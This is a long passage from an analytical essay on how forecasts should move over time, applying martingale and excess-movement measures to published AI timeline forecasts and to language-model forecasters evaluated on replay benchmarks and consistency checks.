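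An average level is an expected value, so its squared changes should add up, on average, to the variance the forecaster started with. The experts' average forecast in 2026 gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which implies a variance of roughly 1.3. The superforecasters' variance was slightly higher. If we use these as rough starting values, the squared changes so far add up to about 3% of the variance for the experts and about 10% for the superforecasters, after about 5% of the time to 2040. Neither figure is suspicious, because news doesn't have to arrive evenly.

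Individual forecasts moved much more than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so the average squared change was at least 0.26. That is a fifth of the variance in a twentieth of the time. The average stayed steady because the increases and decreases largely offset each other. Some of the individual movement is probably random variation in how people fill in surveys.

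Users of Metaculus have changed their minds far more. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites a chart in which their average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The passing of time accounts for only 5 years of that 45-year drop, so the expected date became about 40 years earlier. In December 2025, a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

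According to Ord, AI researchers' timelines also shortened, by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the wording of the question mattered more than the year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a 2023 median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

A few individuals have hardly changed their forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. Assuming a constant hazard, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 implied about 2.5% a year in 2001, but implies about 21% a year with three years left. Legg can defend this increase if he expected progress to be concentrated near the end of the period, as in forecasts based on growing computing power.

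The AI Futures Project thinks these old forecasts have held up well compared with what others said at the time. But people tend to remember early forecasts that still look plausible. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

### Why a moving median proves little

Most of these forecasters publish a year, which, unlike a probability, has no fixed range. Nobody can judge a series of expected values without such a range. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with an expected value that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. A sound probability would almost never do this. But if the quantity could turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion, a tiny chance of an enormous change could balance each swing, and the whole sequence of swings could be nearly certain to occur.

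Dates are a little easier to judge because AI can't arrive in the past. Suppose it is 2027. A sound forecaster's expected year could have a 99% chance of falling from 2045 to 2035 if it also had a 1% chance of jumping to 3035. But its chance of rising from 2035 to 2045 can't exceed 44%, because the possible falls must balance the rise and can't go below 2027. An expected year that kept rising by ten years and falling back would eventually look suspicious.

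Augenblick and Rabin also show that known limits on the outcome provide a partial scale for judging the size of revisions. If AI must arrive between 2027 and 2100 and a rational forecaster's expected year is 2040, the squared changes in that expected year can't add up to more than 13 × 60 = 780 on average. That is equivalent to almost eight changes of ten years each.

This is little help with published timelines, because hardly anyone gives an expected year. A forecaster who thinks that AI may never arrive can't calculate one. Most give a median, which need not be a martingale and can jump on minor news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance of arrival in 2030 and a 49% chance of arrival in 2050, so her median is 2030. If a minor piece of news reverses the two figures, her median jumps to 2050, but her probability of arrival by 2040 falls by only 2 points, a movement of 0.0004 (the square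 of the change). Fifty such jumps would add up to a movement of 0.02.

A forecaster's median can also move while their probability for an earlier date stays the same. In December 2025, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. By the following August, he had moved his median two and a half years earlier, to January 2030. He still gave a 10% chance by June 2027, so someone planning for 2027 had no reason to react to the change.

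### One milestone by one date

The remedy, as Foster and Stine suggest, is to choose one milestone and one date, follow the probability that the milestone arrives by then, and compare how much that probability moves with the starting uncertainty. The next table does this with forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland have published since 2018. Figures in italics are estimates from their medians, percentiles or ranges.

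| Event | Probabilities | Movement so far | Starting uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2040 (Kokotajlo) | 30% (2018), 40% (2020), *80%* (early 2026) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Transformative AI by 2036 (Lifland) | 10% (2021), 20% (2022), *52%* (January 2026) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Automated Coder by January 2030 (Lifland) | *30%* (December 2025), 50% (August 2026) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
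| AI as good as top experts by January 2029 (Kokotajlo) | *60%* (January 2025), 28% (early 2026), *70%* (November 2026) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The first row shows that by early 2026, Kokotajlo's probability for 2040 had moved by less than the total movement a sound forecaster should expect by the time the question is settled, even though his median had moved by decades. The AI Futures Project estimates that his median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By early 2026 it was 2030.

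In the last row, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 at the start of 2025, had moved to the end of 2030 a year later, and then moved earlier again in 2026. Because his probability fell and then rose, it moved more than the probability in the first row, where the median shifted by 40 years. A sound forecast has at most a 56% chance of falling from 60% to 28%, and then at most a 40% chance of rising to 70%, so the chance of both is at most 22%. This is a reason for mild suspicion, but the movement of 0.28 is far below 4.8, the simplest threshold for rejecting a single stream that starts at 60%.

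Excess movement is positive in all four rows, but the rows are far from independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same evidence and have both raised low probabilities because AI improved faster than they expected. Either one shared surprise or starting probabilities that were too low could explain most of the excess. The definitions also vary a little. For example, Lifland's 2021 forecast was for "transformative AI", while his 2026 forecast is for AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

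There can't be any excess movement in the November 2026 revision for one of its main milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo started at 50% for reaching it before 2029, and in any revision from 50%, the movement equals the fall in uncertainty. If he is now at 80%, both are 0.09.

### News, new models and new definitions

A chart of medians doesn't show whether a forecast changed because of events in the world, because the forecaster found a mistake in her reasoning, or because she changed the question.

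The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision came mostly from changes in its reasoning. With Lifland's typical inputs, its old model predicted full coding automation in January 2027, and its new one predicted December 2031. Two of the five extra years came from a smaller projected effect of AI on AI research before full coding automation, partly because the group found a bug and had ignored diminishing returns. Another two came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and from including the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from new estimates of the model's inputs, and the group attributes 0.6 years of it to slower-than-expected progress on METR's benchmark.

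The April 2026 revision had more mixed causes. The results for new models were new information, but Kokotajlo's decision that a one-year time horizon was long enough was a judgement. The revised benchmark was partly a change in measurement, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's old estimate as a doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, and reports tenfold growth a year in the new data.

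In August the group also changed the question. Its members had never agreed whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and they settled on the second. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance that governments will intervene and delay it past 2030. Her ordinary forecast is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. If she switches to the conditional question, her published number rises by 12 points even though she has learned nothing. The two numbers belong to different streams, so the 12-point rise doesn't count as movement.

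Corrections to a model count as movement in the forecast, because people may have acted on the old number and a forecaster who expects to find mistakes can allow for them in advance. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws. He later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

A forecaster can separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes to her model by running the old model on the new data first. The difference between that result and her last forecast is due to the new data, and the rest of the revision is due to the new model. This also shows whether her model changes tend to move the forecast in one direction, in which case she should adjust her current forecast for the next change she expects.

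### Updates that people can see coming

People often criticise AI timelines for drifting in a predictable direction. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses when that criticism is fair. The paper is about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but its argument applies to any probability.

He had noticed that many people became much more worried each time a more capable model came out, even when they had expected it to be more capable. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly clever. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her risk estimate today should be

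(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%.

A forecaster can reasonably predict with 80% confidence that her estimate will rise to 50%, because the likely small rise balances an unlikely large fall. It would be a mistake to say 10% today because the clever model she expects doesn't yet feel real, and then jump to 50% when it arrives on schedule.

Someone can also expect to become more worried about an event that she thinks is unlikely. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign to that effect after one mile. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate to 10%.

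Carlsmith also argues that a sound forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her probability will grow *x* times. He broke this rule himself. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, so his 5% implied a risk of only 8% if it did. When he imagined facing such systems, he realised he would be much more worried than that.

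A forecaster who accepts the METR report's central estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration should give about a 50% chance that the true figure is at least that high. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given it less than 4%. By the same limit, a sound forecast of 4% has at most an 8% chance of ever reaching 50%, so either something unusual happened or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly suspect the model was wrong, although they could not establish which part of it had failed.

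In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and that he expected to shorten his own within a few months. By April, his median date for an Automated Coder had moved more than a year earlier. If he had expected his probability of an Automated Coder by a fixed date to rise on average, he should have raised it in December. But he might have thought a small shortening likely and a large lengthening possible, as with Carlsmith's future model, and we can't tell which from his median alone.

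Carlsmith warns against taking these rules too far. A person who realises that her old number was far too low should say so, even if she would once have thought the change almost impossible. Keeping a bad number to look consistent would make her forecasts less accurate.

### Why broad forecasts must keep moving

Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad probability distribution for when AI will transform the world. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and nobody has a good reason to be sure that the others are wrong. Many experts' forecasts are also broader than their reputations suggest. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

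A forecaster with a broad distribution should expect large revisions later. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive between 2036 and 2040 expects almost no movement in her probabilities for 2029 or 2100. Ord gives roughly 10% for 2029 and 90% for the 2120s, so he should expect movement of 0.09 for each of those dates and more for the dates in between.

A broad forecast will move as time passes, even without news. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance that AI matches top experts during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Suppose January 2029 comes without such an AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. His median would move from the end of 2030 to early 2033, the point by which half of the remaining 72% falls. If there were still no such AI by January 2033, his median would move to after January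 2037.

Each new median comes directly from the forecast published in early 2026, but to outsiders the forecaster seems to keep postponing the date, and headlines about "delays" would follow. Ord worries about this reaction. He expects many people to treat the end of 2027 as a refutation of *AI 2027*, which never claimed to be confident of that year.

Ord also believes that the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until transformative AI is almost here. If he is right, forecasts will change most near the end, as forecasts of winter rain in Australia do, and a sound forecaster should rarely have reason to make a large revision before then. The November 2026 shift would then be a sign either that transformative AI is close or that forecasters overreacted, and a broad distribution is consistent with both.

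### What the outcomes so far favour

Some short-range forecasts about AI can now be checked, and the results Todd published in October 2026 are a first test of the two intuitions about movement. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

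Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but the superforecasters revised their forecasts much more. On the repeated question about 2040, the superforecasters moved by 0.39 levels and the public by 0.07. The experts, who had been less wrong, moved by 0.20. If recent progress has any bearing on 2040, the superforecasters were correcting a mistake that the public mostly left uncorrected. Large movement was therefore evidence of both a worse earlier forecast and attention to the news. However, this compares only three groups, and their members may have revised for other reasons.

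Todd's own record also supports this. At first, his forecasts were about halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower trend before it. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Frequent revision has not always moved forecasts in the right direction. Many forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025. After the release of GPT-5 that summer, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved its author's earlier probability that AI research would be fully automated within three years. Faster progress in 2026 then led others who had lengthened their timelines, including Kokotajlo, to shorten them again. Someone who had ignored the news in both years would have ended up with a similar timeline, though that doesn't make the first revision unreasonable given what people knew in 2025.

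The scenario in *AI 2027* has done fairly well so far. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, their group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

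Accuracy on one-year forecasts is weaker evidence about long-range timelines than it may seem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on the FrontierMath benchmark (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but too low by nearly half on revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do people's jobs, so another year of benchmark scores would not refute her view.

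Real-world effects have been slower to appear than gains in benchmark scores. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasters did underestimate many benchmark scores, but those errors share a cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they shouldn't be counted as independent failures.

A few forecasts with much longer horizons already look badly wrong. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd says that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had forecast only a 7% chance by December 2027.

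But a forecast of when a milestone will be reached can be resolved before its date only if the milestone arrives early. If the researchers were too optimistic about other milestones, we won't know until those dates have passed. The same bias affects some of Todd's comparisons, because by October we can tell if a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but not if it was too high. For now, underestimates of progress are much easier to detect than overestimates.

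## How forecasts made by language models move

A language model can forecast the same event every day at little cost, so it can produce much longer forecast streams than a person. Its forecast can change in three ways. It can differ between runs on the same information, because the model chooses its words partly at random. It can shift during a single run as the model reasons towards an answer. It can also change from one date to the next because news has arrived. Only changes from date to date count as movement, but the randomness between runs makes them look larger.

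### Noise between runs

Noise between runs adds to movement in the same way as random errors in a person's reported forecasts. If each run differs from the model's average forecast by an independent error with variance *σ*², the noise adds 2*σ*² to the expected square of every change, because the old and new forecasts each contain an error. The added movement therefore builds up fastest in streams with frequent forecasts. The table shows how much movement the noise adds over a year of daily forecasts. For comparison, a sound forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25.

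| Standard deviation between runs | Added per revision | Added in a year, one run a day | Added in a year, average of five runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0008 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 5 points | 0.005 | 1.8 | 0.37 |
| 10 points | 0.02 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

Both of the smaller figures are realistic. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports a typical standard deviation of about 2 points for recent models, including GPT-5.5, that forecast whether cancer drug trials would be completed. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small older model changed its forecasts by an average of 6 points between two runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. On about a fifth of the cancer trials, however, a DeepSeek model jumped between 0% and 100% from one run to another. If both answers are equally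 likely, noise adds an average of 0.5 at every revision.

Noise affects accuracy much less than it affects movement. It raises the expected Brier score by only *σ*², so noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points adds 0.0004. A model's daily forecasts could therefore move more than twice as much as they should over a year and still be almost as accurate as forecasts without noise.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses, and only 4% from differences between runs. This is reassuring for comparing cases, but less so for following one case over time. If probability forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across questions, 4% of the variance would mean a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, which is a larger change than most months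 of news would justify.

This noise is easy to measure, because an analyst can run a model ten times on the same information without it remembering its earlier answers, as a person would. The analyst can then estimate *σ*² from those runs and subtract 2*σ*² from each squared change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the general method for separating the variance between questions from the variance between runs. Averaging *K* independent runs divides the noise variance by *K*.

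### Drift within a chain of reasoning

A sound reasoner's probabilities should form a martingale from one step of reasoning to the next. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was true of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, discussed contested opinions from an online forum and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each stage.

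The researchers fitted a straight line,

change in probability = *M* × earlier probability + constant,

and called the slope *M* the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the earlier probability doesn't help to predict the change. With a score of 0.04, a question that starts 50 points above another will move a further 2 points above it, on average, in one step of reasoning.

When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These scores are small but apply to each step, so at 0.037, two questions that start 20 points apart would be about 29 points apart after ten steps. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the forecast scores differed significantly from zero.

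If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, uncertainty falls more than the movement justifies, so excess movement is negative. The model's reasoning then ends in a confident conclusion that no new evidence supports. Checking only for high volatility would miss this problem.

He et al. also found that set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. Where the Martingale Score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Where it was about 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25. They could not show the same link for the paper reviews.

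The judge may account for some of these results. The opening lines of an answer often reveal only a leaning, which GPT-4o might read as 65%, and then read the firm conclusion as 90%, even if the model would have said 90% when asked at the start. This would produce a positive score without any faulty reasoning. The link with accuracy doesn't rule it out, because models that reach firmer conclusions also lose more when they are wrong. (Random errors by the judge would have the opposite effect and push the score below zero.)

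Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, needed no judge because they read the probabilities directly from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Since the model received no new information, the average probability of each option should have stayed constant, but it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

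The drift shrank when the researchers first showed the model a few answers it had generated separately, but greater stability did not always bring better calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, as the number of these answers went from zero to one to five, Llama's accuracy rose from 50% to 74% to 78%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.13 to 0.15 to 0.20. Quiz questions are very different from forecasts of distant events, but the experiment shows that a model's own past answers can shift its probabilities as if they were evidence. This matters for any system that keeps notes on its earlier forecasts.

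Making a model calculate its revisions by the rules of probability helps little if the estimates used in the calculation are poor. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can carry out searches and other steps by itself, which rewrites its probability and a summary of the evidence after each search. In one version, the model estimated how strongly each piece of evidence favoured the event, and a formula calculated the new probability. That version was less accurate than letting the model state a new probability directly.

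### Revising as news arrives

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, were among the first to test how models revise their forecasts from one date to the next. Their test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news item. They took each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched the previous week's news for the article that best matched the comment. A model gave a probability before and after seeing the headline, and they compared its revision with that of the Metaculus community.

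The researchers concluded that the models often revised in the right direction but by too little, though the figures for direction are weak. The best model matched the community's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers asked directly which way the forecast should move, the best model was right 49% of the time. Giving it all the news so far, instead of only the latest item, reduced this to 44%, partly because the models then reported changes where the community had not moved.

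Part of the apparent sluggishness may come from the test itself. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a revision of 2 percentage points, while even a tiny change in the community's forecast counted as a move. The community can also be slow or wrong. The results are also dated, since the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading models even then.

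More recent tests replay past events to stronger models. In Ye, Wang and colleagues' *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket in the spring of 2026. They forecast each event on several dates, giving 797 event-date pairs. Each time, a model could search a news archive that stopped at that date, and it either started afresh or received a notebook it had written on the previous date. The table gives average Brier scores, which run from 0 to 2 here because many events had several possible outcomes.

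| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without search | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Models with search, starting afresh | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with search and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The forecasts improved mostly when there was new evidence. Ye and colleagues ranked the intervals between dates by how much new evidence the other models had recorded in their notebooks. For models that started afresh, the Brier score fell by 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. The models that recorded the most new evidence also tended to improve the most.

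For a sound forecaster, the expected fall in the Brier score equals the expected movement. The Brier score of the models that started afresh fell by 0.064 between the first and last thirds, so their forecasts should have moved by roughly that amount. The market should have moved by about 0.16. Movement well beyond those amounts would be noise or error. The models' forecasts improved less than half as much as the market's, though traders may have had information that was missing from the archive.

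Forecast-Dojo is less useful for studying how models behave when nothing happens, because it leaves out events whose market prices had been nearly flat and directionless, and favours dates with large price changes. Noise between runs would be easiest to see in the quiet periods it excludes.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is the other large replay. It gave agents the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026 one day at a time and let them decide when to revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The questions listed no possible answers, so the agents also had to come up with their own. GPT-5.5 did best, and by the end the answer it rated most likely was right on 25% of the questions.

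In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without revising them, so their forecasts would have looked perfectly stable on a chart. The researchers had to add instructions encouraging them to revise. GLM 5.1, which revised least often in the main runs, performed poorly.

Agents that did revise could still be held back by their old forecasts. Goel and colleagues started several models from the same set of bad forecasts, made by the weakest model. All of them finished the three months with a worse score than they would have earned by making no forecasts, even though they could see how badly they were doing as questions settled. In another comparison, GPT-5.5 was right on 24.8% of questions after revising day by day, and on 31.2% when it forecast each question from scratch one day before settlement. Anchoring to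 old forecasts may explain some of this gap, but the model could also give each question its full attention when it started from scratch.

An agent that starts afresh every day doesn't carry over old mistakes, but each revision includes all the random variation between runs. Keeping notes can make its forecasts steadier. Goel and colleagues observed that agents with a memory often kept a sensible forecast when a search found only weak evidence, and three models did worse without a memory. But they also saw agents treat their own earlier notes as established facts and become overconfident. In Forecast-Dojo, notebooks cut the cost of running the five commercial models by a median of 24%, but improved accuracy for only half of the 12 models.

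Agreement between agents can also be misleading. When three copies of one DeepSeek model could see their combined forecast, their predictions converged, even though the scoring rewarded them for differing from the crowd. Predictions from copies that ran separately moved further apart. A steady consensus among agents that see each other's forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they reached the same answer independently.

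Information about the outcome can also leak into a replay. The model may then start close to the right answer and hardly move, as a forecaster with a resilient and accurate forecast would. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily this can happen. Search engines returned pages with later information despite date limits, and a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the virology institute that became famous in the pandemic. Models may also find human forecasts of the same question and copy them, in which case their movement reflects the crowd's updates. FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo reduce these risks by using fixed archives of dated news and events from after the models' training.

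### Consistency checks

Movement tests compare forecasts of one event made on different dates. Another approach compares forecasts of related events made on the same date. Neither requires knowing the outcome. For example, if a model gives a 50% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks. They generated sets of related questions, asked the model each question separately and measured how far the answers broke the rules of probability. For one check, they asked for the probability of *A*, the probability of *B* if *A* happens, and the probability of both. The product of the first two should equal the third.

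To put the checks on a common scale, the researchers imagined a trader who bets against the model's probabilities, and calculated the largest profit he could guarantee himself whatever the outcome. If the model gives *p* to an event and *r* to its not happening, that profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

When two answers should total 100%, answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, the threshold chosen for failing a check. Answers of 50% and 51% give a profit of only 0.0001, so small random differences count for little. Answers of 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but the profit is 0.057 because an error of a given size matters more near 0% or 100%.

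The researchers tested versions of eight models from 2024 and compared each model's consistency to its Brier score on resolved questions. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check (guaranteed profit) | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* if *A*, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
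| Forecast equals its expected value after news | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the third row is a version of the martingale property. The model gives its current probability for an event, its probabilities for that event if some other event does or does not happen, and the probability of that other event. This check was among the weakest guides to accuracy, but a second way of scoring the same answers gave 0.77 and 0.06, so the result is unstable.

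Some of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The combined checks had slightly stronger correlations, but the group of models was small and is now old. Noise can also make a model fail a check. A model whose forecasts near 50% vary by 5 points between runs would fail the check on an event and its opposite about 16% of the time, even if its average forecasts were consistent. If the forecasts varied by 2 points, it would almost never fail.

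Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent on a chosen check. The model then did better on that check, but neither its results on the other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster who says 50% to everything would pass several of the checks. One who never revises could pass all ten if her original forecasts were consistent with one another, so checking consistency on one date can't replace testing how she responds to news.

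The researchers also published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that settle in 2028. Anyone can score a model on them now and see in 2028 whether its consistency predicted its accuracy. Until then, the evidence that consistency predicts accuracy comes from questions that settled within a few months.

### Steady growth and the chance that it stops

More capable models usually forecast better, but not always at long horizons. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the history of a quantity and asked for five percentiles of its future value. They scored the answers with a measure that adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalizes a forecast that is far too high more than one that is slightly too high. The table shows the correlation between the models' general capability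 and their accuracy. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Quantity | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow, peak and decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a similar fall | +0.61 |
| Measles in American states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in American states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
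| American house prices after 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |

The problem appeared when growth was faster than linear and could suddenly reverse. More capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it further. Their 90th percentiles rose with the trend while their 10th percentiles hardly changed, so they made enormous errors when growth stopped. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian hyperinflation from late-1980s data. Its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its median forecasts followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

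Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 cases but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models nearly always recognised the inflation crises when asked directly. The result also depends on how the forecasts are scored. More capable models did better (+0.45) on yes-or-no questions about the same strategy games, because a Brier score at a single threshold does not measure how far a forecast overshoots that threshold.

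The researchers picked the house-price, hyperinflation and COVID-19 series because their trends had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail this way. The measles data are better evidence, since they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect. None of the real-world horizons exceeded about four years. Each model forecast each series from a single starting date, so the study has no forecast streams.

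A forecast can be steady because it ignores the chance that a trend will stop. Many AI forecasts extend quantities that have been growing exponentially, such as revenue or the length of tasks that models can complete. Suppose the growth has a 10% chance of stopping each year. A sound forecaster gives it a 48% chance of lasting seven more years, while a model that simply extends the trend gives nearly 100%. If growth continues for a year, the sound forecaster raises the probability of it lasting to the same end date to 53%. The model's forecast stays near 100%, so it will be steadier than the sound forecaster's every year until the growth stops.

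A model's steady forecast of AI progress may mean only that the recent trend has not yet broken. Asking the model for the probability of a break, and for its 10th and 90th percentiles as well as its median, would show whether it has allowed for one. The possibility of a break is not a reason to expect progress to stop soon, and people who extended the recent trend have mostly done better than those who doubted it.

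## Judging long-range forecasts before the outcome is known

The tests of movement all rely on forecasters publishing what they believe. But a forecaster who knows that people will judge her by how her forecasts move has a reason to publish something else. If the outcome is decades away, it will be a long time before anyone can score her forecasts against it and correct her.

### What a forecaster gains by holding still

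Suppose a forecaster published 30% last year and has since seen evidence that moves her real opinion to 60%. She wants a good Brier score at settlement, but she also knows that her readers distrust large changes. If she now publishes *f*, the costs she can influence are

(*f* − 0.6)² + *λ*(*f* − 0.3)².

The first term is the expected harm to her Brier score from not publishing her real opinion. The second is the cost of moving, and *λ* is how much steadiness matters to her compared with accuracy. The total is smallest when

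*f* = (0.6 + 0.3*λ*) / (1 + *λ*).

If steadiness and accuracy matter equally (*λ* = 1), she publishes 45%. If accuracy matters less because nobody will score her until 2050, *λ* might be 4, and she publishes 36%. Each following year she closes part of the remaining gap, which produces the smooth, predictable revisions that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts.

When readers reward movement instead, *λ* is negative. At *λ* = −1/3, she publishes 75%, which worsens her expected score as much as publishing 45% would. She exaggerates every change of mind, including those caused by noise. Below −1, the reward for moving exceeds the loss in accuracy, and she gains by changing her forecast even when there has been no news.

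A forecaster can hide her revisions by publishing rarely. If she goes from 50% to 70% and back within a year but publishes only in January, her record shows no movement. A fixed publication schedule at least stops her from choosing convenient dates. Excess movement is a harder measure to exploit, but moving further from 50% produces negative excess, so she could offset earlier swings by edging towards 0% or 100%.

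Gelman and colleagues describe similar pressures on election forecasters. A bold forecast that fails can hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a bold success helps it, which is a reason to stay near 50%. Events that FiveThirtyEight gave a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and those it gave an 80% chance happened 88% of the time, though these figures come from few elections. Forecasts kept near 50% also move less, so readers may mistake this caution for steady judgement. But forecasters also face some pressure to sound sure, much as customers prefer a mechanic who confidently names a fault to one who admits he doesn't know.

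Competing forecasters who want to protect a reputation tend to move towards the consensus, while those in a contest that rewards only the best forecast exaggerate whatever they know that others don't. News organisations also want something new to report each day, and small changes in a candidate's chances give them that even when the changes are only noise. Gelman and colleagues support these points with economic models and examples but doubt that the models would predict much about election forecasters, so the size of these distortions is unknown.

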